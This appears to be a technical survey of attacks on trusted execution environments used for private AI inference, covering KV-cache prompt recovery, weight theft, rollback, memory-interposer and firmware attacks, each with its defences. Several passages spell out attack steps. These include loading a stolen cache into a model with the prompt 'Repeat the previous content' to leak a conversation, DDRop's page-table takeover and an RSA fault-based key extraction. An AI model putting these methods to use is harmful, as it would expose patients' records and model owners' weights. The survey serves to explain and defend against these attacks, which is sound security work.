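The KV cache grows with the length of a conversation and can reach many gigabytes. To handle more users, some services move it out of the TEE to ordinary memory or storage, where the operator can read it. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether the operator could also recover the prompt from the cache.

For each token, every layer's cache contains two lists of numbers, called the key and the value. The value is *v* = *xW*, where *x* represents the token and *W* is a matrix of weights. If *W* has an inverse, the attacker can calculate *x* = *vW*⁻¹ and look it up in the embedding table. In the first layer of an older model, LLaMA-7B, this recovered the text perfectly. Most newer models compress the keys and values to save space, so *W* usually has no inverse. In deeper layers, *x* also mixes information from several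 tokens.

In Luo and colleagues' second attack, which doesn't need the inverse, the attacker tries likely tokens one at a time in a copy of the model and compares each resulting cache entry with the stolen one. The right token is the one whose entry is much closer. An attacker who had first studied how the model's cache behaves on known inputs could recover 1,000 real chat prompts almost perfectly from any one of the layers tested.

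The attack depends on having the right weights. The researchers could still recover much of the text from the first layer of a fine-tuned model using the weights of its public base model, but they recovered almost nothing using the weights of an unrelated model. In a third attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content", which often reveals the gist of the conversation.

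These attacks start from data that the service has already put outside the TEE, so they do not break the TEE itself. Luo and colleagues consider ordinary encryption too slow for the cache and propose KV-Cloak, which scrambles it with secret matrices and a fresh random shuffle for each block. KV-Cloak usually added less than 1% to response times. They may be too pessimistic about encryption, since GPU confidential computing already encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPU with a modest slowdown. KV-Cloak is new, and similar custom schemes for protecting weights have failed. The safer choice for the hospital is a service that keeps the cache inside the TEE or encrypts it with a standard cipher before it leaves.

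### Stealing weights from partly shielded models

Dense multiplication reads all the weights in a fixed order, so the memory addresses it accesses reveal the model's size and shape but not the values of its weights. Attackers need another channel to recover those values. *HyperTheft* (2024) used repeating ciphertext to recover the weights of neural networks inside a TEE. AMD's ciphertext hiding now blocks the software version of that channel on processors that support it. According to Jo and colleagues, Spielman and colleagues recovered model parameters from enclaves by combining page faults with single-stepping.

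Some designs keep only part of the model in the TEE, which gives attackers an easier target. They were developed to work around small enclaves and GPUs without a confidential mode. Early versions ran a few sensitive layers in the TEE and the rest outside, so much of the model was unprotected. Later versions scramble the weights, send them to an ordinary GPU and keep the key in the TEE.

The TEE also has to hide the data it sends to the GPU. To do this it adds random noise *m* to the data *a*. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights *W*,

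(*a* + *m*)*W* = *aW* + *mW*,

and the TEE subtracts *mW* to get the result. But calculating *mW* for fresh noise takes as much work as calculating *aW*, so the TEE gains nothing by using the GPU. The shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors and their products in advance, and to mix them in new random proportions each time.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) showed that this shortcut exposes the weights. It attacked TransLinkGuard, a scheme that hides a layer by shuffling its weights into a secret order. The TEE has to shuffle the data the same way, and the noise is meant to hide that order from the GPU's owner.

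Suppose the data has three positions and the TEE hides it by adding multiples of a single noise vector, which is (1, 2, 3) after shuffling. The attacker submits (0, 0, 0) and gets back pure noise, such as (4, 8, 12), which reveals that the noise is always a multiple of (1, 2, 3). The attacker then submits (1, 0, 0) and gets back (2, 5, 6). Subtracting twice (1, 2, 3) leaves (0, 1, 0), so the shuffle moves the first position to the second. Repeating this for the other positions reveals the whole order, which lets the attacker recover the weights.

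With ten noise vectors, the full attack took about 6 minutes per layer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 101 minutes per layer for a 405-billion-parameter one, so all 32 layers of the smaller model would take just over three hours. The stolen copy was as accurate as the original and generated 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version. Using more noise vectors lengthened the attack only in proportion to their number.

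The same weakness defeats a method for detecting tampering. Two schemes, Soter and TSQP, add test inputs whose answers they already know to the data they send to the GPU. They build these tests from a small fixed set of vectors, so an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. In the hospital example, the operator could alter the model's medical advice without failing a check.

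Saini and colleagues tested their own reimplementations of the schemes. They also assumed that TransLinkGuard would use precomputed noise, because the 8-billion-parameter model took 187 seconds to begin answering a 128-token prompt with fresh noise, compared with 3.6 seconds with precomputed noise. The model company can avoid choosing between the two by renting GPUs with a confidential mode, which keep the whole model inside the boundary.

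### Hiding the lookups

The most direct defence against TDXRay is to replace the hash map with a data-oblivious one. Hornetz and colleagues stored the Llama 3.2 vocabulary in such a map and found that lookups took 52 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds per token. At 5 microseconds per lookup, 10,000 lookups would take 0.05 seconds, and the model usually takes far longer than that to answer.

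The oblivious map stores every token in a slot of the same size, so developers have to choose a maximum length. A limit of 32 bytes would exclude 3,976 tokens, which made up only 0.0018% of a large sample of Wikipedia text. The researchers measured the map by itself on a desktop processor, not a complete tokenizer in TDX. The number of lookups would still reveal roughly how long the prompt is. Even so, the overhead is low enough that the hospital can reasonably ask the model company for the map. Randomizing the hash function with a secret would add less overhead, but an attacker might recover the secret or find a way around it.

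The server could protect the embedding table similarly, by scanning all of it for every token. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with two-byte weights, the table takes up about 1 of the model's 16 gigabytes, and the server already reads nearly all the other weights for each new token, so the extra work would be noticeable but probably tolerable.

Sparsity is harder to protect. Turning it off stops SparSEEty but loses a speedup of up to two times. Oblivious RAM would hide which neurons the server uses, but with higher overhead. TENNOR, an oblivious training system from Qu and colleagues, suggests that a specialised design can do better. It finds the relevant neurons by searching several parts of one table instead of one part of each of 50 tables, which cuts the tables' memory use by a factor of 50. But Qu and colleagues designed it for tasks such as recommending products, and it doesn't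 show that a language model could generate text this way at an acceptable speed.

### Detecting the attack

Hornetz and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that the guest could monitor its own performance and raise an alarm if page faults or cache misses rise well above normal. This seems most promising during TDXRay's search for the vocabulary, when the server ran about ten times slower than usual for hours. Restarting the server regularly would force the attacker to repeat the search, although the researchers describe faster ways to search.

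Detection is less promising once the search is over. Tokenizing a question under attack took a fraction of a second, and Jo and colleagues designed SparSEEty to keep the slowdown small. A busy server's speed could easily vary by 7% for reasons unrelated to an attack. An alarm would also come too late to protect any record the attacker had already read.

In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and six companies interested in private AI, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They propose that Intel let a guest forbid the host from blocking its pages, since many confidential VMs never need the features that depend on such blocking. That would stop the page tracking in both TDXRay and SparSEEty. To close TDXRay's cache channel, Intel would also have to change how its processors handle cache lines that share an address but have different encryption keys.

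## Freshness: rollback and replay attacks

The attacks described so far expose secrets. A rollback attack instead makes a protected system accept an older, validly encrypted state as current, and the attacker doesn't need to decrypt anything to do it.

Suppose the model server keeps an encrypted list of each patient's allergies. On Monday one patient's entry is "none". On Tuesday a doctor adds penicillin, and the server writes a new version. The operator has kept a copy of Monday's ciphertext and puts it back on Wednesday. Confidentiality still holds, because the operator can't read either version. Integrity in the narrow sense also holds, because the server wrote the old entry and the operator hasn't altered it, so it decrypts correctly and passes every check. The server lacks freshness, the guarantee that data read is the latest version written.

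An operator can roll back the files a TEE stores, the memory it is using, or the firmware beneath it.

### Stored state and forking

A TEE loses the contents of its memory when it stops. Angel, Basu and colleagues explain in *Nimble* that applications therefore have to use ordinary storage, which the operator controls, to save anything they will need after a restart. SGX enclaves use sealed storage, in which the processor derives a key from a secret in the chip and the enclave's identity, and the enclave encrypts its state with that key. After a restart, the same enclave on the same processor can get the same key again. A confidential VM more often uses an encrypted disk and gets the key from a key server after attestation, as in the hospital example.

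Neither method provides freshness. The key stays the same, so every version the TEE ever saved still decrypts, and a restarted TEE has no record of which came last. A date inside the file doesn't help, because a file dated Monday is also what the TEE would find if it had last run on Monday. Chockler and Gotsman likewise write that a TEE protects a program only while it runs, and that an attacker can revert its stored state undetected once the power is off. The operator controls when the machine restarts, so it can create this opportunity at any time.

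In a forking attack, the operator starts two copies of a TEE from one saved state. A doctor connected to the first copy adds the penicillin allergy, while a doctor connected to the second still sees "none". Each copy's data appears up to date from within that copy. To prevent both attacks, a system must ensure that its state develops in one unbroken line and never goes back. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) calls this property state continuity.

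### Spending a privacy budget twice

Rollback is most useful against programs that track how much of a limit remains. Suppose the hospital lets outside researchers ask statistical questions about its records through a program in a TEE. The program uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer so that it reveals little about any one patient. Each answer still causes some privacy loss, and the losses add up. The hospital limits the total, called the privacy budget, to 1. Each query uses 0.1, so the program answers ten queries and refuses the next.

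The program saves the remaining budget in its sealed file. A dishonest researcher who is working with the operator asks ten questions. The operator then restarts the TEE with a copy of the file from before the first question, when the budget was still 1, and the researcher asks ten more. After *r* successful rollbacks, the totals are

queries = 10(*r* + 1)  and  privacy cost = *r* + 1.

Suppose each question asks how many patients have a certain rare disease. A standard way to answer using 0.1 of the privacy budget is to add noise with a standard deviation of about 14 patients to the count. Averaging *n* answers divides the noise by √*n*, so the ten permitted answers leave an error of about 4.5 patients, which hides any individual fairly well. After 99 rollbacks, the researcher has 1,000 answers and an error of about 0.45 patients. Someone who already knew about all the other patients could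 then usually tell whether a particular person was in the count.

The operator can reset a query limit in the same way. If the model company limits each account's daily queries to make its model harder to copy, and the server stores the count, a rollback gives the account a new allowance. Angel and colleagues describe this problem for the messaging app Signal, whose users can recover their keys with a short PIN. The recovery service runs in a TEE and stores the number of wrong guesses. If it allowed five guesses at a four-digit PIN, an attacker could try all 10,000 PINs with 1,999 rollbacks.

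Rollback can also undo a revocation. Suppose the company finds that a fine-tuned version of its model repeats patient details and adds that version to a list of models the server must not load. An operator who restores the earlier list and weights can bring that version back. The weights still match the hash the company once published.

### Hardware counters

The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, which trusted hardware can increase but never decrease. Each time the TEE saves its state, it raises the counter, say from 57 to 58, and seals the new number with the data. After a restart, it compares the sealed number with the counter. The TEE rejects a file from before the last save because it contains 57. In the privacy example, the TEE has to record the spending before it releases the answer, or the operator could take the answer and stop the machine before the save.

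A counter can also cause false alarms. If the server crashes after the counter reaches 58 but before the new file is on disk, the newest file still contains 57. *Rollback and Forking Detection* points out that the TEE can't distinguish this from a rollback, so it may report an attack when the operator is honest.

*CRISP* (2024) calls the counters that Intel provided for some SGX processors impractical because of their performance and usage limits. The counters in Trusted Platform Modules, the security chips on many motherboards, are also slow and wear out fairly soon. *CRISP* instead uses a counter in replay-protected flash storage, which responds faster and lasts much longer.

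*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) avoids most of the delay by raising the counter only when its service starts. The service checks that its database version *v* equals the counter *c*, then raises *c* before accepting any requests. *v* stays less than *c* while the service runs, and a proper shutdown makes them equal again. A second copy started from the same database finds them unequal and exits, which also prevents forking. But a crash leaves them unequal too, and the design treats every crash as an attack. A power cut could therefore leave the hospital waiting for someone to recover the service by hand.

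A hardware counter is also tied to one machine, but cloud operators routinely move workloads between machines. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) handles this by transferring the old value as an offset. If the counter was at 58 on the first machine, the second machine's counter starts at 0 and the TEE adds 58 to it. The protection then depends on the migration software as well as the counter.

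### Counters kept by groups of machines

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) has several processors store counters for one another. An enclave sends each new counter value to enclaves on other machines, which hold it in protected memory, and retrieves the latest value from them after a restart. This avoids slow counter hardware, and an operator can't roll back the counter by restarting one machine because the others still hold the latest value.

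Angel and colleagues turned this idea into a cloud service called *Nimble*. It keeps a ledger for each application, which can add entries but can't remove them. Small programs called endorsers run in TEEs on several machines and keep track of the end of each ledger. When an application restarts, it requests the latest entry and includes a fresh random number. Each endorser signs its response together with that number, so the operator can't reuse an old response.

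The application accepts an answer only if a majority of the endorsers signed it. Suppose there are five, and A, B and C signed the latest entry. Any later majority needs at least three endorsers, so it must include A, B or C, and none of them will sign the older entry. The operator can restart an endorser, but the endorser then loses its memory and its signing key, so it can't sign under its old identity.

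*Nimble* also handles a crash in the middle of an update, which causes problems for a simple counter. The application first saves its new state with the next number, then adds a hash of that state to the ledger. If it restarts and finds the saved state one step ahead of the ledger, a crash interrupted the update, so the application completes it.

With data held in memory, the service processed about 50,000 requests per second and answered in roughly 3 milliseconds. With data in Microsoft's Azure Table storage, spread over several sites, reads were as fast, but writes fell to about 3,000 per second and took 30 milliseconds. That is still easily fast enough for a hospital's privacy budget or revocation list. The researchers used a program verifier to prove the core protocol correct, assuming that the endorsers' TEEs work as intended and that nobody attacks them physically. If a majority of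 endorsers fail at once, the service must either stop or risk accepting old data.

An application that detects a rollback still doesn't have its latest data. *Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes rollback detection, after which a program may be unable to continue, from rollback resistance, which also recovers the lost data. Detection is enough for the privacy budget, since the program can refuse all further queries. But a doctor reading the allergy list needs the current entry, so the hospital would have to keep another copy that the operator can't roll back.

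For small amounts of state, a simpler option is to store the counters and the list of withdrawn models on the company's key server, which the model server already contacts each time it starts. This works if the key server is outside the operator's control, but the model server then needs a connection to it for every update.

### The counter tree in early SGX

A running TEE's memory needs a much faster check, because a processor reads and writes memory billions of times per second. In the original SGX, the processor kept a version number for each line of memory and used a tree to protect these numbers. Each node held eight version numbers and an authentication code. The code depended on those eight numbers and on a number in the node above that changed whenever the lower node did.

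If an attacker restores an old line, its version number no longer matches. If the attacker also restores the old version number, the check on the node that holds it fails, because the number above that node has changed. Restoring the node above moves the failure up another level. The top number is inside the processor, where the attacker can't change it.

The number of levels in the tree depends on the size of the memory. The original SGX protected about 128 megabytes (2²⁷ bytes), which is 2²¹ = 8⁷ lines of 2⁶ bytes each, so its tree needs 7 levels. A server with 512 gigabytes has 2³³ = 8¹¹ lines and needs 11 levels. The nodes take up about a seventh as much space as the data, which is 18 megabytes for the original SGX and 73 gigabytes for the server. Intel dropped the tree from its server design because very little of the larger tree would fit in the processor's cache.

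Current servers rely on access control instead. SEV-SNP, for example, stops the hypervisor from writing to a guest's private pages but doesn't cryptographically check that the data in them is current. An attacker can therefore make a guest read stale data by stopping the guest's writes from reaching memory, or by changing memory through a route the access checks don't cover.

### CacheWarp

*CacheWarp* (2023) rolled back guest memory writes on AMD's SEV-ES and SEV-SNP entirely in software. When a guest changes a value, the processor stores the new value in its cache first and copies it to memory later. The x86 instruction INVD empties the cache without copying anything. A malicious hypervisor could interrupt the guest at the right moment and run INVD, and the guest would then continue with the old value from memory. *CacheWarp* also describes how the hypervisor could let some writes through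 and drop others.

A single lost write can defeat a password check. Suppose the model server sets a variable to 1 when it accepts a password and to 0 when it rejects one, and the variable still holds 1 from an earlier login. If the hypervisor drops the write of 0 after a wrong password, the server reads 1 and lets the intruder in. The paper's three case studies include an attack on RSA in an Intel cryptographic library. None of these attacks required a bug in the guest's software.

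AMD could fix CacheWarp because the flaw was in how its processors handled one instruction. *StackWarp*, a paper on a later attack, reports that microcode updates mitigate CacheWarp on Zen 3 processors and that Zen 4 has a permanent fix.

The same kind of failure has since appeared in another part of AMD's design. In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found that a hypervisor could change a setting that controls how the PSP, AMD's security microcontroller, reads memory. The PSP then ignored newer values in the main processor's caches and used stale ones. The hypervisor could exploit this to switch a confidential VM into debug mode and gain full access to the VM's memory. The attack succeeded every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers they tested. AMD accepted the attack as in scope and assigned it CVE-2025-54509.

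### BadRAM and Battering RAM

Memory aliasing makes two addresses refer to the same memory location. Access checks are based on addresses, so they may protect one address and leave the other open to the hypervisor. The hypervisor can then copy a guest's ciphertext through the unprotected address and put it back later. It still can't read the data, but the guest accepts the old ciphertext as current.

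*BadRAM* created aliases by tampering with the memory module's small configuration chip, which describes the module to the server at startup. If the chip reports twice the real capacity, the server uses addresses that don't exist, and the module maps them to the same memory as real addresses. AMD and Intel responded with firmware that checks for aliases when the server starts.

Battering RAM, from October 2025, gets past this check with an interposer that fits between a DDR4 module and the processor and does nothing during startup. According to the researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), they can later turn it malicious by flipping a switch. Keysight explains that the device then grounds two address wires, so addresses that differ only in those wires lead to the same memory cell. The device consists of a circuit board, a microcontroller and two analog switches, and costs less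 than $50.

Intel's server version of SGX encrypts all enclaves with one key. Ciphertext from a victim's enclave therefore decrypts correctly in an attacker's enclave at the same address, so the researchers could read and write any enclave's memory. According to Red Hot Cyber's *With 50 dollars and physical access to the server, the Cloud goes* (2025), they also extracted the key behind the server's attestation reports. AMD's SEV-SNP uses a different key for each virtual machine, which prevents that kind of copying. But the researchers could still replay a machine's own old data, and used this to make a false virtual machine pass attestation.

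Intel says Battering RAM was specific to its third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4. Newer servers use DDR5, and for almost a year the hospital could have avoided active attacks of this kind by requiring a DDR5 server.

### DDRop

DDR5 modules receive commands in a new format, which makes address manipulation like Battering RAM's impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can drop writes without changing addresses. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers consider it the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system.

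The attack exploits how memory modules handle errors. Each command includes a parity check. If the check fails, the module discards the command and alerts the processor over a separate wire. The interposer causes a parity error on a chosen write and blocks the alert. The module discards the write and keeps the old data, which still decrypts correctly. The processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

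The parts for an interposer and its controller cost $159 per unit in a batch of ten, excluding research and assembly. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, the device runs at DDR5's full speed, so a customer can't detect it by checking for slow memory. Installing it takes a few minutes at the server. After that, the attacker works entirely in software, with control of the hypervisor and boot firmware. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician could install the device, someone could plant it before delivery, or authorities could compel access. AMD and Intel exclude such physical attacks from their threat models.

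On TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to take over the secure page tables, which translate a guest's private addresses and which only the TDX module can edit:

1. The attacker runs a confidential VM and leaves prepared data in a page of memory, encrypted with that VM's key.
2. The hypervisor gives the page to the TDX module for use as a new page table.
3. The module writes empty entries over the old contents, but the interposer drops those writes.
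4. The prepared data remains and decrypts into page-table entries that the attacker chose.

The attacker's VM can now map its own memory onto any physical address in the server. This step works every time and does not depend on a bug in the victim's software.

In the first case study, the researchers used an attacker's VM to overwrite the debug setting that TDX stores for a victim's VM. This setting is normally off because it lets the hypervisor read the VM's memory. The two VMs have different keys, so the overwritten setting decrypted to random data, which had a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need two on average and would succeed within ten about 99.9% of the time. The hypervisor could then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the original ciphertext. In the example, the operator would get the patient records and any weights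 in CPU memory, and the server's next attestation report would look normal.

In the second case study, the researchers replaced the launch measurement of an attacker's VM with that of a legitimate VM. They could write any value without noise because the attacker's VM and the record that holds its measurement use the same key. The TDX module then issued a valid report with the false measurement. An operator could use this to run a model server that copies every patient record, and the company's key server would release the disk key to it.

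TDX's integrity mode determines which of these attacks work. The default, logical integrity, relies on the ownership bit attached to each line of memory. Cryptographic integrity adds the optional 28-bit authentication codes.

| Result | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity (optional) |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on debug mode in another tenant's VM and reading its memory | Works | Prevented |
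| Forging the launch measurement of the attacker's own VM | Works | Works |

Authentication codes stop the first attack because data written with the attacker's key has the wrong code for the victim's VM. The second attack still works because the attacker uses only one key. The codes also don't detect a dropped write, since the old data and its old code stay in memory and still match. The hospital and the model company should ask for cryptographic integrity because it protects a running server from the first attack, but it doesn't prove that the server is running the right software.

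The forged reports are also harder to exclude than those in TEE.fail. Intel could revoke a stolen signing key, but here the real TDX module signs the report with the server's own key. A list of approved processors would exclude a machine in an attacker's home, but not an approved server containing an interposer. However, the attack as demonstrated requires a device in the server that produces the report.

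DDRop also affects SGX on Intel servers and AMD's SEV-SNP. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that they interfered with protected virtual machines on AMD but forged attestation only on TDX.

### Firmware downgrades

When AMD or Intel fixes a flaw in its firmware, the old version still has a valid signature, because the signature only proves who made the firmware, not that it is current. An operator who reinstalls the old version brings the flaw back.

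Attestation reports therefore include version numbers. The model company's key server can set a minimum version and withhold the disk key from any machine running an older one. For the TDX flaw that made single-stepping possible again in 2025, for example, the minimum would be the first TDX module version with the fix.

A compromised old version might report a false number, which AMD prevents by making the signing key depend on the firmware versions. A chain of hashes shows how this can work. Let *H* be a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and let *K*₅ be the secret for version 5. The secrets for the earlier versions are then

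*K*₄ = *H*(*K*₅)  and  *K*₃ = *H*(*K*₄).

If the operator installs version 3, the chip gives that firmware only *K*₃. The firmware can't calculate *K*₅ from *K*₃, so it can't sign a report as version 5. Version 5 can calculate the older secrets, but that gives an attacker no advantage.

The operator might also wait until the key server has checked the report and then install the older version. SEV-SNP reports therefore include a committed version, which is the oldest firmware the machine will still accept. The key server should check this number as well as the current one. For long sessions, the hospital can periodically request a new report containing a fresh random number, so that the operator can't send an old one.

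Version numbers help only with flaws that the manufacturer has fixed. They don't reveal an interposer, and manufacturers can be slow to mark a vulnerable version as out of date. They also don't cover the tenant's own software. Angel and colleagues give the example of an operator who rolls a confidential VM back to an older operating system with a known vulnerability. The company used to accept that VM's measurement, so it has to remove old measurements from its key server's list when it releases a fix.

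Sometimes the company will want to return to an earlier version, for instance if an update makes the model server give wrong answers. A strict counter would treat this as an attack. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* proposes Rebound, a system that blocks rollbacks of programs, settings and data unless a policy authorizes them. The hospital should have a say in that policy, because whoever can approve a rollback can also restore an old flaw or a spent privacy budget.

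## Attacks by the hypervisor and firmware on the protection itself

DDRop and the other interposer attacks need someone to install a device inside the server, but other attacks get similar results using only software the operator already controls.

A confidential VM still depends on untrusted software for ordinary services. The hypervisor passes interrupts to the guest and can change many processor settings, and the host's boot firmware helps determine how data moves around the chip. Trusted components such as AMD's PSP therefore have to work on a machine that an attacker may have configured. If they don't check a setting that the protection depends on, they can leave the guest unprotected even when they otherwise work correctly.

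These attacks need no physical access, so they fall within AMD's and Intel's threat models. Both companies assign CVEs to them and release fixes, which they have mostly declined to do for interposer attacks.

### Malicious interrupts

An interrupt makes a processor pause its current program and run a handler. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a hypervisor can abuse this. Their attack, Heckler, injected an interrupt through which old 32-bit programs requested services from Linux. Linux put the result of the supposed request in a register that programs also use for the results of their own functions. If the interrupt arrived just after a login program had rejected a password, the new value could make the program accept the password.

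Heckler worked on both SEV-SNP and TDX. Linux developers changed the kernel to block it, and *StackWarp* lists interrupt attacks of this kind as mitigated.

### RMPocalypse

Later attacks on AMD servers targeted the reverse map table (RMP), which keeps the hypervisor from overwriting or swapping a guest's pages. The table is too large to store on the processor, so AMD keeps it in main memory and uses some of its entries to protect the memory that holds it. This works once the table is complete. While the server is still creating the table, something else has to protect it:

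1. The hypervisor sets aside memory for the table and asks the PSP to start SEV-SNP.
2. The PSP checks the processor's settings, including some that control where memory accesses go.
3. The PSP blocks other components from writing to the table's memory, both at the processor cores and at the memory controller.
4. The PSP writes the initial table, lifts the block at the memory controller and turns on the table's checks.

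Schlüter and Shinde (2025) found in *RMPocalypse* that the blocks in step 3 were incomplete, so the hypervisor could still change the table during start-up. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD described the flaw as a race condition, in which the outcome depends on the order of two events. According to slides for the researchers' Black Hat talk, the attack failed when they prevented the processor from caching the table's memory, so they first suspected a fault in how AMD keeps caches and memory consistent.

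RMPocalypse broke all of SEV-SNP's guarantees by corrupting a single entry in the reverse map table, without redirecting the PSP's writes or leaving the table empty. On Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, the researchers forged attestation reports, injected code into a guest, restored old register values and turned on debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read a guest's memory.

### Fabricked

AMD's current server processors consist of several smaller chips joined by an interconnect called the Infinity Fabric, which routes each memory access to main memory or to a device such as a graphics card. The boot firmware (BIOS or UEFI) sets some of the routing rules because the motherboard's manufacturer knows which devices are attached. SEV-SNP treats this firmware as untrusted. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde confirmed that they could replace part of the firmware with their own code and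 still start SEV-SNP.

The PSP sets the rules for main memory, and the researchers could not change them. But they could change the rules for devices, and they found that the Infinity Fabric checks those first. If a device rule covers an address in main memory, data meant for that address goes to the device instead.

The researchers' firmware used such a rule to divert the PSP's writes while the PSP was setting up the RMP. The table's memory therefore stayed full of zeros, and an RMP in that state doesn't stop the hypervisor from accessing guests. Schlüter and colleagues could then read and write a guest's memory, turn on debug mode and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time.

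AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to a missing check in the PSP's firmware. The PSP can lock the routing registers during start-up, but it did not verify that they were locked.

### BreakFAST and Staleus

BreakFAST also misdirected the PSP's writes, but it targeted the Control Fabric instead of leaving the RMP uninitialized. The Control Fabric is a 4-gigabyte range of addresses through which software configures the chip's components. AMD lets the hypervisor write to only some of these addresses, while the PSP can write to all of them.

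XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) describes two hardware components that together provide a 1-megabyte window onto this range. One sets the window's position and the other passes data through it. The hypervisor isn't allowed to move the window, so the attack makes the PSP do it:

1. The hypervisor changes the routing so that an ordinary PSP write to main memory reaches the component that positions the window.
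2. It then redirects another PSP write into the window, with data that the attacker chose.
3. The hardware accepts both writes because they come from the PSP.

Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because the attacker gets a more privileged component to misuse its authority. The ETH Zurich team used it to turn off the unit that restricts devices' access to memory. Any device with direct memory access could then reach a guest's memory. The team also forged attestation reports and turned on debug mode, both with a 100% success rate. The attack worked on Zen 4 and Zen 5 and required only control of the hypervisor. AMD (2026) warned that the more serious of the two underlying flaws might also let an attacker run code on the PSP.

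Staleus made the PSP ignore the main processor's caches, without changing where the PSP writes or how the RMP starts up. The PSP can then read stale data from memory, as discussed earlier. The reverse can also happen when the PSP writes to memory, because the cache may still hold an older value that the processor later copies over the PSP's data. Schlüter and Shinde used both effects to forge the page that stores a guest's debug policy and attestation data.

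AMD and the researchers disagree about how hard the attack is to carry out. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that a practical attack depends on precise timing. According to *Staleus*, the attack needs neither single-stepping nor any particular code in the guest. The attack never failed in the researchers' tests, so the hospital should not rely on the timing requirement for protection.

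### Mior

In November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Mior, another way to corrupt the RMP during start-up. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that the attack redirects the PSP's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, for which the researchers used a graphics card. They believe the PSP checks the values it has written by reading them back, and the card could return those values from its own memory.

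Start-up therefore finished without an error, but part of the real RMP stayed uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then rewrite the table's protections. According to The Hacker News, in all 1,000 attempts the researchers turned on debug mode in a guest that prohibited it, then read and wrote its memory. In a separate test, they copied a harmless guest's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious guest's attestation reports described the harmless software. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on.

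The attack requires control of the BIOS and the hypervisor, and a suitable device in the server. These are hard for an outside intruder to get, but the operator normally has all three.

The researchers tested only one chip, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no machine with those chips whose BIOS they could modify. AMD lists corrected SEV firmware dated August 12, 2026. It planned to give server manufacturers platform firmware in December and to fix embedded chips later.

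### StackWarp

The attacks on the RMP exploit how AMD servers start up or route data, whereas StackWarp exploits a setting inside a processor core while a guest is running.

A program keeps temporary values and return addresses on a stack. A register called the stack pointer marks the top of the stack and moves down by 8 each time the program pushes an 8-byte value. AMD's processors have a stack engine that adds up these movements in advance to save time. An undocumented control bit turns the engine on or off for a whole core, including both threads that share the core under simultaneous multithreading (SMT).

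When a guest runs on one thread and the hypervisor uses the other, the hypervisor can turn the stack engine off just as the guest pushes two values. Both values reach memory, but the stack pointer doesn't move. When the hypervisor turns the engine back on, the processor applies the missing 16 bytes all at once. By choosing when to turn the engine off and on, the hypervisor can shift the pointer up or down by as much as 640 bytes in one step, without reading any of the guest's memory. The guest may then use the wrong value or return to the wrong place in its code.

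The researchers, from the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, found the bit with an automated search that flipped processor settings and watched for errors in a guest. They used it in four complete attacks:

- They recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from an Intel cryptographic library.
- They logged in through OpenSSH, a remote login program, without the right password.
- They bypassed sudo's password check by making Linux report that the current user was the administrator.
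- They ran their own instructions in the guest's kernel by moving the stack pointer to data they had placed there.

The RSA attack needed only one faulty signature. An RSA public key contains a number *N* = *pq*, and anyone who finds the secret primes *p* and *q* can calculate the private key. To save time, many libraries calculate a signature *s* in two halves, one for each prime, and then combine them. A correct signature of a message *m* satisfies *s*ᵉ ≡ *m* (mod *N*), where *e* is a public number. If StackWarp corrupts only the half for *q*, then *s*ᵉ − *m* is still divisible by *p* but not by *q*, so

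*p* = gcd(*s*ᵉ − *m*, *N*).

For example, let *p* = 11, *q* = 3, *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *m* = 2. The correct signature is 29. If an error in the half of the calculation done modulo 3 changes the signature to 18, the attacker calculates 18³ − 2 = 5,830. The greatest common divisor of 5,830 and 33 is 11, which reveals *p*.

*StackWarp*, published in January 2026, advised operators to disable SMT on affected servers immediately, since the attack needs a second thread on the guest's core. Operators already had another option by then, as AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists microcode fixes from July 2025. Operators who have installed the fix no longer need to disable SMT because of StackWarp, though doing so still removes some side channels.

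### Forged microcode

The hypervisor can also load microcode updates, so the processor has to check that each update comes from AMD. Researchers at Google found they could defeat this check and load their own microcode. The processors verified signatures with a function that is secure only if its key stays secret, but AMD had used a key from a published example. AMD disclosed the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, in February 2025.

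Schlüter and Shinde note that AMD's microcode performs the security checks on instructions that change the RMP. An operator who could replace the microcode could therefore remove these checks and undermine SEV-SNP. AMD released an update that corrects the microcode signature check, and attestation lets tenants verify that a server has the update.

### The review of TDX 1.5

Google and Intel searched TDX for flaws of this kind in 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) examines version 1.5 of the TDX module, which lets operators move a confidential VM to another server while it is running and lets a confidential VM contain other virtual machines. The new features and their supporting data added 34,862 lines of code.

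The reviewers studied the source code with analysis tools and language models, and tested attacks on a real server. They did not examine the quoting enclave or the VM that helps with migration, and they had no access to the source code of MCHECK, an Intel component that checks the platform's configuration.

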